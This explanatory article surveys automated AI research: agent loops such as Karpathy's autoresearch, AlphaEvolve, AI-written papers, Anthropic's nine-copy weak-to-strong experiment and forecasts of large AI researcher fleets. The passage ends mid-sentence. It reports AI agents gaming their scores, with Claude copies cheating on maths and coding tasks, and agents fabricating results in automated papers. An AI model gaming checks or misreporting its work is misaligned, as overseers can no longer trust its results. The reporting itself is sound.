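# Automated AI research and the prospect of large fleets of fast AI researchers

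## The idea of AI that does AI research

AI research automation means handing the work of developing AI over to AI systems, from writing code to choosing which questions to study. Leading AI companies already use their own best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help build better ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters.

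Many forecasts depend on a further step, in which a company runs thousands or millions of copies of a model that can do research, each working faster than a person. The workshop's participants saw a danger that people inside the company would understand and control less of what it builds, and that everyone else would have less time to react to each new capability. Most agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is. Some expected fast progress to very capable systems, while others expected a plateau well short of that.

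### The research cycle

AI research is mostly experiments. A researcher picks a question, such as whether training on more worked solutions makes a model better at mathematics. They design a test, perhaps comparing two small models that differ only in their training data, then write the code and start the run. When the scores arrive hours or weeks later, they check whether any improvement is real or came from test answers leaking into the training data. Then someone decides whether to drop the idea, try it again on a larger model, or build it into the company's next flagship model, and the cycle starts over.

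*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, splits this cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and lists more than sixty tasks under them. The "run" phase includes monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the public service online. Toner and colleagues sort the work by job instead. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, keep training runs going and collect data.

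Most of these steps consist of thinking and typing, but running the experiment mainly takes chips and time. The computing power used to test ideas, mostly by training models, is called *experiment compute*. Choosing the question takes almost no computing but a great deal of *research taste*, which is skill at telling which problems and experiments are worth doing. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that the remaining human advantage lies in that kind of judgement. It also says that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still require compute.

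That last qualification matters more as automation increases, because an automated laboratory has to divide its chips between running the automated researchers and running their experiments.

### Training once, running many times

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, usually many billions, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. Training sets the numbers. The training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the program adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

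Running the finished model is a separate and much smaller job. The numbers stay fixed, a request goes in, and the chips compute an answer one fragment of text at a time. *Inference compute* is the computing power a company uses for this.

Large fleets are conceivable because training a model is separate from running it. Each human AI researcher needs about two decades of schooling and then years of practice, but a company that has trained one capable model can load the same file onto more chips and have a second worker with the same skills within minutes. Each running instance, working on its own task, is a *copy*, and all the copies that a developer runs on research at one time make up its *fleet*. The fleets under discussion have thousands or millions of copies. By comparison, the researcher Tom Davidson guesses in *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer,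 that only "double digits" of top human researchers drive today's biggest innovations.

The number of AI researchers and their speed are different advantages. *Serial speed* is how fast one copy works through a chain of steps, as a multiple of human speed. A thousand copies at human speed can try a thousand separate ideas in a week, but they can't finish a project in a week if it would take a person a year and each step depends on earlier ones. One copy with a serial speed of 50 could, if no step requires waiting for something slower.

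### Where progress comes from, and how to measure it

Models improve for three main reasons. Companies train them with more compute, researchers find better algorithms, and the training data gets better.

The simplest source of AI progress is more compute. Kwa (2026), a research note by a staff member of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that the supply of compute triples every year. Better algorithms let a laboratory get more out of the chips it has. If a new training method needs 1,000 chips for a month to produce a model as good as one that used to need 3,000, the method is a *compute multiplier* of 3. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. A company that triples its chips and also finds multipliers of 2 and 1.5 has nine times the effective compute it started with.

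Data includes both text and practice tasks. One company employee at the workshop Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. Like better algorithms, better data yields more capability from the same chips, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

An automated researcher could work on algorithms and data right away. It could also help design chips, but somebody would still have to manufacture them, install them and supply the power.

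Effective compute measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. *Situational Awareness*, a well-known forecast, extended the effective-compute trend until it reached an automated AI researcher. Epoch AI objects that the amount of compute needed to match a top human is only a guess. The usual alternative is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. By Anthropic's account, the horizon on software tasks was only about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours a year after that.

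Task length, the measure behind the 180-fold rise in two years, does not track difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The first of the two Claude jumps covered most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Epoch AI adds that the tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear test of success.

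### Why twice the research is not twice the progress

People who say that AI has made research "twice as fast" may mean either labour uplift or the pace of progress. *Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI increases the useful work human researchers do in a given time. With an uplift of 2, they do two weeks' work in one. The *pace of progress* is the rate at which model capabilities improve, expressed as a multiple of an earlier rate. It is normally smaller than labour uplift.

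An experiment might take five days, with two for a researcher's work on the design, code and results, and three for training on the chips. If an AI assistant doubles the researcher's speed, the human part shrinks to one day and the whole experiment takes four, so experiments finish only 25% faster. Even if the assistant did the human part instantly, the three days of training would remain, for a speed-up of 1.67 times. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit, because people there could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

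The example is too rigid in one respect. A researcher with a spare day can prepare a second experiment, if there are chips for it, or think harder about which experiment deserves the chips. Economists allow for such substitution with a smoother formula. Kwa uses one that he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

The exponents determine how much each input affects progress. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2 gives 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so doubling the researchers' output makes progress about 46% faster. Doubling the pace of progress requires a labour uplift of about 3.5. Tripling compute with no labour uplift gives 3^0.45, or about 1.64.

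Nobody has measured those exponents precisely. Kwa presents the note's assumptions as personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in its April 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a labour uplift of 4 would make progress only 1.75 times as fast, while the formula gives 2.1. A lower figure makes sense if some progress comes from larger training runs, because faster researchers don't make those runs any larger.

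The two quantities can look far apart, as they do in figures from Anthropic in February 2026 that a commenter compares in the LessWrong discussion of that essay. In a survey, 16 staff put their own speed-up at about 2.5 times on average, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%. The formula would turn 2.5 into about 1.7, which explains some of the gap. The rest is most likely due to people overrating how much the tools help them.

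### From Good's argument to a company goal

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. The mathematician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, explained how this could happen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good named an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.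 Later quotations often drop this condition, but *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes it.

The argument considers only intellect, but design is only part of the research cycle, and even a brilliant designer has to wait for the training run. The premises don't specify how long one round of improvement takes, or whether each round is as easy as the last. The argument also assumes a more capable machine than necessary. A company could start the loop with a machine that is good at AI research, even if it doesn't beat everyone at everything.

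This loop is now called *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still, with little or no human work. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), found that some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others mean AI that does the whole job by itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told them that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which fits the looser meaning. Toner and colleagues write that some observers see present use as about as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, worries about AI doing the whole job, because the process gets faster as AI takes over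 more of it.

Full automation of AI research is now an openly stated aim. Transformer notes that OpenAI's 2023 framework for assessing its models treated an AI that "improves itself" as a danger to watch for. By October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was announcing target dates, and in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* he calls these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research. Elon Musk told an audience in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at xAI, which makes the Grok models. Anthropic is more guarded, writing that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

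The companies warn about the technology they are building, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, and Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, both focus on this tension in their coverage for *TIME*. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The companies also have commercial reasons to promote the prospect. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it speculative and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared. That assessment found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before.

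OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its first target, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

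## How current AI systems carry out research

The AI systems that do research today are *agents*, which are language models inside programs that let them act on a computer. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This is enough to edit code, start a training run and look at the result. Given a goal and a metric, an agent can repeat the research cycle on its own. It proposes a change, writes the code, runs a short experiment and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and then tries another.

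### One loop from start to finish

The best-known version is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. It gives an agent one graphics chip, a small language model to train, and three files. The first prepares the data and holds the scoring code, and the agent may not edit it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change any of it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions and is the only file that the human edits.

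Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes. The score is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on how the model splits text into pieces, so the agent can redesign the model and still compare results fairly.

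Suppose the agent wants to halve the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its numbers. Smaller batches allow more adjustments in five minutes, but each is based on less text, so the agent has to test whether the change helps. It changes a line of code and starts the script. If the run crashes, the agent may fix an obvious mistake and try again. Otherwise it counts the experiment as a failure, a rule that *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the task. If the run finishes with a lower score than the best so far, the agent saves the new code as its starting point. If not, it restores the old code. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

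The batch-size change comes from a real run of 83 experiments, shown in a chart by Karpathy that the website Garry's List reproduces. The agent kept 15 changes, including halving the batch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut its training time by 11%. According to adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One of the 20 improvements fixed an oversight by the people who wrote the code, who had left part of the model without regularisation, the usual way to keep a model from fitting its training text too closely.

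Fewer than 3% of those 700 experiments led to an improvement. That rate is acceptable when each failure uses only a few minutes of computing. VentureBeat reported that another user's agent ran 35 experiments overnight on a small desktop computer, and 26 of them failed or crashed.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that large companies have used for years to tune models by automated trial and error. Kahn quotes his reply that the older methods could not write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up on the internet. AutoML could have found a better batch size, but noticing the missing regularisation required a system that could read the code.

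The agent tuned a model far smaller than the one it ran on, so it was not improving itself. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to run swarms of agents that tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones. He calls this "just engineering", though he admits that a leading laboratory's training code is vastly longer than 630 lines.

Agents can also diagnose a problem before they try to fix it. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent twelve hours into a project to improve a language model through further training. The agent had set up a program to wake it when a certain line appeared in the training log. It then compared the model's test answers from before training with those after 25 steps, and found that just as many ran over the length limit. The model picked its words with some randomness in training but always picked the likeliest word in the test, so the training never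 addressed the failing behaviour. The agent read the relevant code and rewrote it so that a quarter of the practice attempts used the test's method of picking words. It also filtered the practice problems, stopped the running job and trained with the new code.

### Evolving a population of programs

Karpathy's loop keeps one current best version and discards any change that doesn't immediately improve it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that the human defines "what" and the system works out "how". A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each candidate automatically.

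AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The system runs the edited program, scores it, adds it to the database and starts the next round. Candidates first face tests that need little compute, and only the promising ones go on to tests that need more. A fast, cheap model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger, slower one supplies occasional better ones. Because the database also holds programs that aren't the best, the system can keep a useful idea from a mediocre program and combine it with others later. It took 15 successive mutations to produce one set of changes to a procedure for finding faster ways of multiplying matrices.

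The gains at Google are unusually solid evidence because the company measured some of them in live use. In its data centres, a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding which machine should take which job. Engineers tried the formula in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve's search had not used, and then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

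AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code for multiplying matrices by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training. By Amdahl's law, the gap between 23% and 1% implies that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is a compute multiplier of about 1.01, and doubling effective compute would take around 70 such savings.

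The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that this kind of optimisation used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but the standard design software independently caught the same inefficiency at a later stage.

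A year later, Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system of the same name as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update lists successes but does not count the problems on which AlphaEvolve made no progress.

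### Systems that write whole papers

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI first released in 2024, covers more of the research cycle. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes its four phases. The system first generates ideas within a given subfield of machine learning and searches the literature to discard those too close to existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments, taking notes after each one. Next, it uses the notes and charts to write a conference paper with citations. Finally, an automated reviewer grades the paper.

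In 2025 the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which. One of the three scored 6.33 on average, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI says this was higher than the scores of 55% of the human-written papers. The team then withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand.

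Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at every stage and chose which three to submit. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the same papers would still have appeared, but among others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but it means that the system's best paper is a poor measure of its usual output. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Common faults included naive ideas, code that did not implement the idea properly, and inaccurate citations.

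A case report of this kind needs only one success to show that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds, because the failures may never be published. Those failures also add to the cost of each success. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) puts the cost of an automated paper at as little as $15, but if only one in a hundred were worth reading, each good one would cost $1,500 plus the labour of finding it.

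Two projects from 2026 published or graded everything their systems produced. *FARS* (2026) released all 166 papers from one public run, with the code, logs and results behind each. Experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and the work was judged reviewable and "occasionally strong".

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had agents write 117 papers, with three attempts per agent at each of 13 computer science topics. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, those by Anthropic's Claude Code matched the average human submission to ICLR. When the reviewers could also look at the code and data, scores dropped sharply, and none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. Some agents had made up results, some had run experiments too small to show anything, and some had not followed their own plans. The share of papers that did not match the underlying work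 was 5% for OpenAI's Codex and 77% for Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Those results also weaken one of Lu and colleagues' more hopeful findings, that paper quality rises steadily with newer models and more computing. They measured quality with an automated reviewer, which agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other but judges only the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording a paper changed its score although the reported content stayed the same. A system that uses such a reviewer to improve its papers may learn to write more persuasively without doing better research.

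*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a physics system that ran for six days without scientific help from people, searched about 11,000 papers and wrote a manuscript with three candidate findings. The system's built-in checks could confirm that its calculations were consistent with each other, but not that the findings were true.

### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), several agents work in parallel from a shared record of every trial, including its score, running time and any failure, so that one agent can avoid repeating another's crash.

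In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can train a stronger one to perform better than the weak model does. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

In the experiment a small model, the teacher, labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. It makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, then learns from those labels. The teacher's own accuracy is the floor, and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

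performance gap recovered = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a hypothetical case where the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the method scores 0.75.

Each of the nine copies of Claude had its own isolated workspace, a server that returned scores, a forum for posting findings and a store for sharing code. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Some of their ideas were simple. One, which scored 0.68 on its own, was to train the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them.

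Starting each copy in a different direction helped, even if the direction was as vague as reweighting the data. Without this, the copies soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. This matters for forecasts about large fleets, because a thousand copies of one model may have far fewer than a thousand different ideas. The copies also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing. When they could choose their own workflow, they ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

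The copies' score of 0.97 and the human researchers' 0.23 were reached under unequal conditions. Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers worked about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the copies' 800, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the final test into practice material. The $18,000 cost covers the 800 hours, but not the many earlier development runs or the staff time spent building the test.

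The methods' results on material that the copies had not practised on are a better guide. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own announcement, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems produced no improvement beyond chance. According to the announcement, the trial used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work at scale. It fits their broader observation that the copies' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data at hand.

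The copies also cheated. On a mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, because that answer was usually right. On a coding task, another ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the copies found new ones after each fix. People detected the cheating entries and disqualified them.

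In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played. That is fair for the experiments, which the copies designed themselves, but it omits that people chose the problem, devised the testbeds for the baselines, removed shortcuts from the data and checked the results. The announcement is more careful, stating that the team deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

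### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. As evidence, it described how its staff use coding agents, often several at once, and how often those agents succeed. It did not describe any single project that the system carried out from start to finish.

The agents mostly write research and infrastructure code, and high-level planning is only a tiny part of their output. They increasingly monitor training runs and give technical help, and they seem to be good at repairing OpenAI's own research systems. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

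People still steer the work closely. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so success on the multi-day tasks it also expects of its intern presumably depends even more on human help. This doesn't contradict the claim, since the intern is meant to work under direction and human interns need help too. But it is far from an agent completing a three-day task on its own.

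Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI met the goal by its own metrics. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the published rates exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. The announcement sets no pass mark by which an outsider could judge whether a system counts as an intern. As a case report, it shows that agents do useful work every day across a large research organisation, which the April project could not show. It provides weaker evidence of what any one agent can do unaided.

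### Why a quick, clear score matters

All the strongest results above came from problems with an automatic score, partly because attempts at such problems can be tested quickly. Karpathy's agent made 700 attempts in two days and found 20 improvements. If each attempt had taken a day, the same sequence would have lasted almost two years. More chips would allow more attempts to run in parallel, but later attempts could then learn less from earlier ones.

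The score also has to be calculated without human judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Karpathy's loop works because the error on unseen text either went down or did not. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, says the system cannot search for a solution if someone has to judge each candidate by hand. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that agents are good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips partly because it is easy to verify that the new version is faster and gives the right output.

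Even a clear score may not measure what the designers want. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied Karpathy's loop to software that aligns text with recordings of Quran recitation. The winning program did about ten times better on unseen data than one that people had refined by hand for months, and it replaced that program in the working product. The paper's main question, though, was whether an unsupervised agent pursues the intended goal or the literal score. To guard against the latter, Karpathy puts the scoring code off limits to the agent, and in the system with specialist agents, a separate script times each run so that an agent's code can't report its own speed.

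How far this approach can go depends partly on whether running many experiments can replace research taste. Anthropic suggests that if experiments are cheap enough, agents could stumble on what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen, and the hard part of research would become designing good tests. The April project supports this for one problem, in which each training run used a small model and took less than two hours. Clark adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that radical new ideas are rare. He thinks AI can already automate much or all of the engineering, but is unsure how much of the research it can automate.

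The argument is weakest where experiments are expensive. Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may fail on large ones, and that some ideas which fail on small models might have worked on large ones. A loop that tests ideas only on small models would discard the latter before anyone tried them at full size. A company can't do 700 full-size training runs, so it has to choose a few ideas to test at that size. At OpenAI, a person still makes that choice.

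## How many AI researchers could run, and how fast

Forecasts of automated AI research describe fleets much larger than nine copies of Claude, ranging from 200,000 copies to the equivalent of 100 million researchers. These figures are hard to compare because forecasters count different things. To describe a fleet fully, a forecast has to give the quality of each copy, the number running at once, their speed, and the resources they use, usually as a share of the company's computing power.

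### What the forecasts describe

The most exact definitions come from the technical supplements to AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines a *superhuman coder* by two conditions. A company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Coding here includes building an experiment but not deciding which one to build. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same conditions for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including that decision.

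Speed in these definitions means how quickly an agent completes a task. A companion forecast, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, explains that the agents need not write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person. An agent that thinks 60 times as fast but needs twice as much thinking would qualify. At a company with 1,000 researchers, a fleet that just met the definition would have 30,000 agents doing as much coding as 900,000 top coders.

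The scenario itself has larger fleets. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, treated as equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher thinking at about 50 times human speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement behind these figures, gives a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027 in its summary, but its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at a speed that works out to about 32 times human speed. The summary's fleet would do more than twice as much thinking on the same budget.

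Dario Amodei gave a looser but more famous description in a 2024 essay. He defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats the definition word for word and asks readers to picture 50 million such people. The copies in his definition run on the chips that trained the model, so a company that ran all of them would need other chips to train the next model.

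Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the largest estimate. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" running day and night from about 2027.

Multiplying copies by speed puts the forecasts on one scale, the number of people who would have to work around the clock to do as much:

| Forecast | Quality of each worker | Number | Speed | Number × speed |
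|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, at a company with 1,000 researchers | top coder | 30,000 | 30 | 900,000 |
| AI 2027, March 2027 | best human coder | 50,000 | 30 | 1.5 million |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | superhuman AI researcher | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |
| Amodei | above a Nobel Prize winner | millions | 10–100 | tens of millions or more |
| Situational Awareness | expert AI researcher | not fixed | not fixed | 100 million |

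The totals differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because of different assumptions about chips and how much text a researcher's thinking amounts to.

### Counting the copies

A language model works in *tokens*, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. The number of copies that a set of chips can run depends on how many tokens the chips can produce and how many each copy needs:

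copies = usable inference compute / (computation per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a company has a million chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros). That is about the rating of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. If 20% of the chips' total capacity goes to useful work, together they perform 2 × 10^20 useful operations a second.

For each token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and many models use only some of them for any given token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, which is within the range that Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. At that rate, computers performing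 2 × 10^20 operations a second could process about 10^9, or a billion, tokens a second.

If an AI worker at human speed needs 10 tokens a second, chips that generate a billion tokens a second can run 100 million workers. At ten times human speed, each worker needs 100 tokens a second, so the same chips can run 10 million.

Aschenbrenner calculated his 100 million in a similar way, but used prices instead of operations. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, and an hour on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, cost about $1. He therefore treated an hour on one chip as equivalent to 33,000 tokens. With tens of millions of chips, this gives about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute would produce 6,000 an hour, so a trillion is equivalent to 167 million people. He rounded this up to 200 million and then set aside half the chips for experiments.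 The trillion tokens require about 30 million chips, so ten million chips would have given a third as many workers. The estimate is rough, and Aschenbrenner offers it only to show plausibility.

### Harsher assumptions

The million-chip example is generous in at least four ways.

**Memory.** The formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip generating text often spends more time fetching numbers from memory. For every token, the chips have to move the model's parameters from memory to the processors. Companies run hundreds of copies in step so that the chips can fetch the parameters once for all of them. The copies share the parameters, but each needs its own *cache*, which holds a processed form of all the text it is working with, including its instructions, the code it is editing, and the output of its last command. This cache can't be shared with other copies, and it grows with every token.

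Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much context length matters when the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 runs on racks of 72 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. The model's trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and fetching them once takes just under a thousandth of a second. Each running copy also needs a cache, which is about a quarter of a gigabyte with 8,500 tokens in context and about 4 gigabytes with 128,000, a length that long coding sessions easily reach. At 128,000 tokens, the caches of a few hundred copies add up to more data than the parameters.

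The chips also have to read the input before they write anything. Epoch AI, which checked its model against 111 real test runs, estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The figure drops to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token, so writing uses about 3%, 1% and less than 0.1% of the chips' peak speed in these three cases, compared with the 20% assumed in the example.

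The lowest of those figures is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent that has just read a large codebase can often keep its cache for the next step. The percentages are also lower because they compare output with the chips' peak speed in their lowest-precision arithmetic. For a fleet of coding agents, 1% is a reasonable pessimistic value.

No one knows how many tokens equal an hour of a human researcher's work. Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens a minute, which is fewer than 2 a second. Denain and colleagues start from an estimate that people think at 380 words a minute, which gives about 8 tokens a second. Dean assumes 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. At Denain and colleagues' rate, the same chips that run Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would run only about 20 million.

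All these figures assume that a token of AI output is worth as much as a token of human thought. Denain and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this assumption. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) independently uses a figure equivalent to 100 tokens per second. This method seems better because it measures work done, but it applies only to tasks that the model can do.

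If half of a copy's attempts end in nothing usable, each finished task takes twice as many tokens. Only failures that a person would have avoided should count here, because human researchers also run many experiments that don't work.

**Other uses for the chips.** The example assumes that every chip is used to run AI researchers. Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025, and most of that served customers. Customers will want more. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold. Dean expects the leading company of late 2027 to use 6% of its computing power to run automated researchers and 35% for their experiments, with most of the rest going to training, practice data, customers and monitoring. The share for running researchers stays low because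 more of them would only compete for the same experiments.

Putting harsher values into the formula gives a very different fleet:

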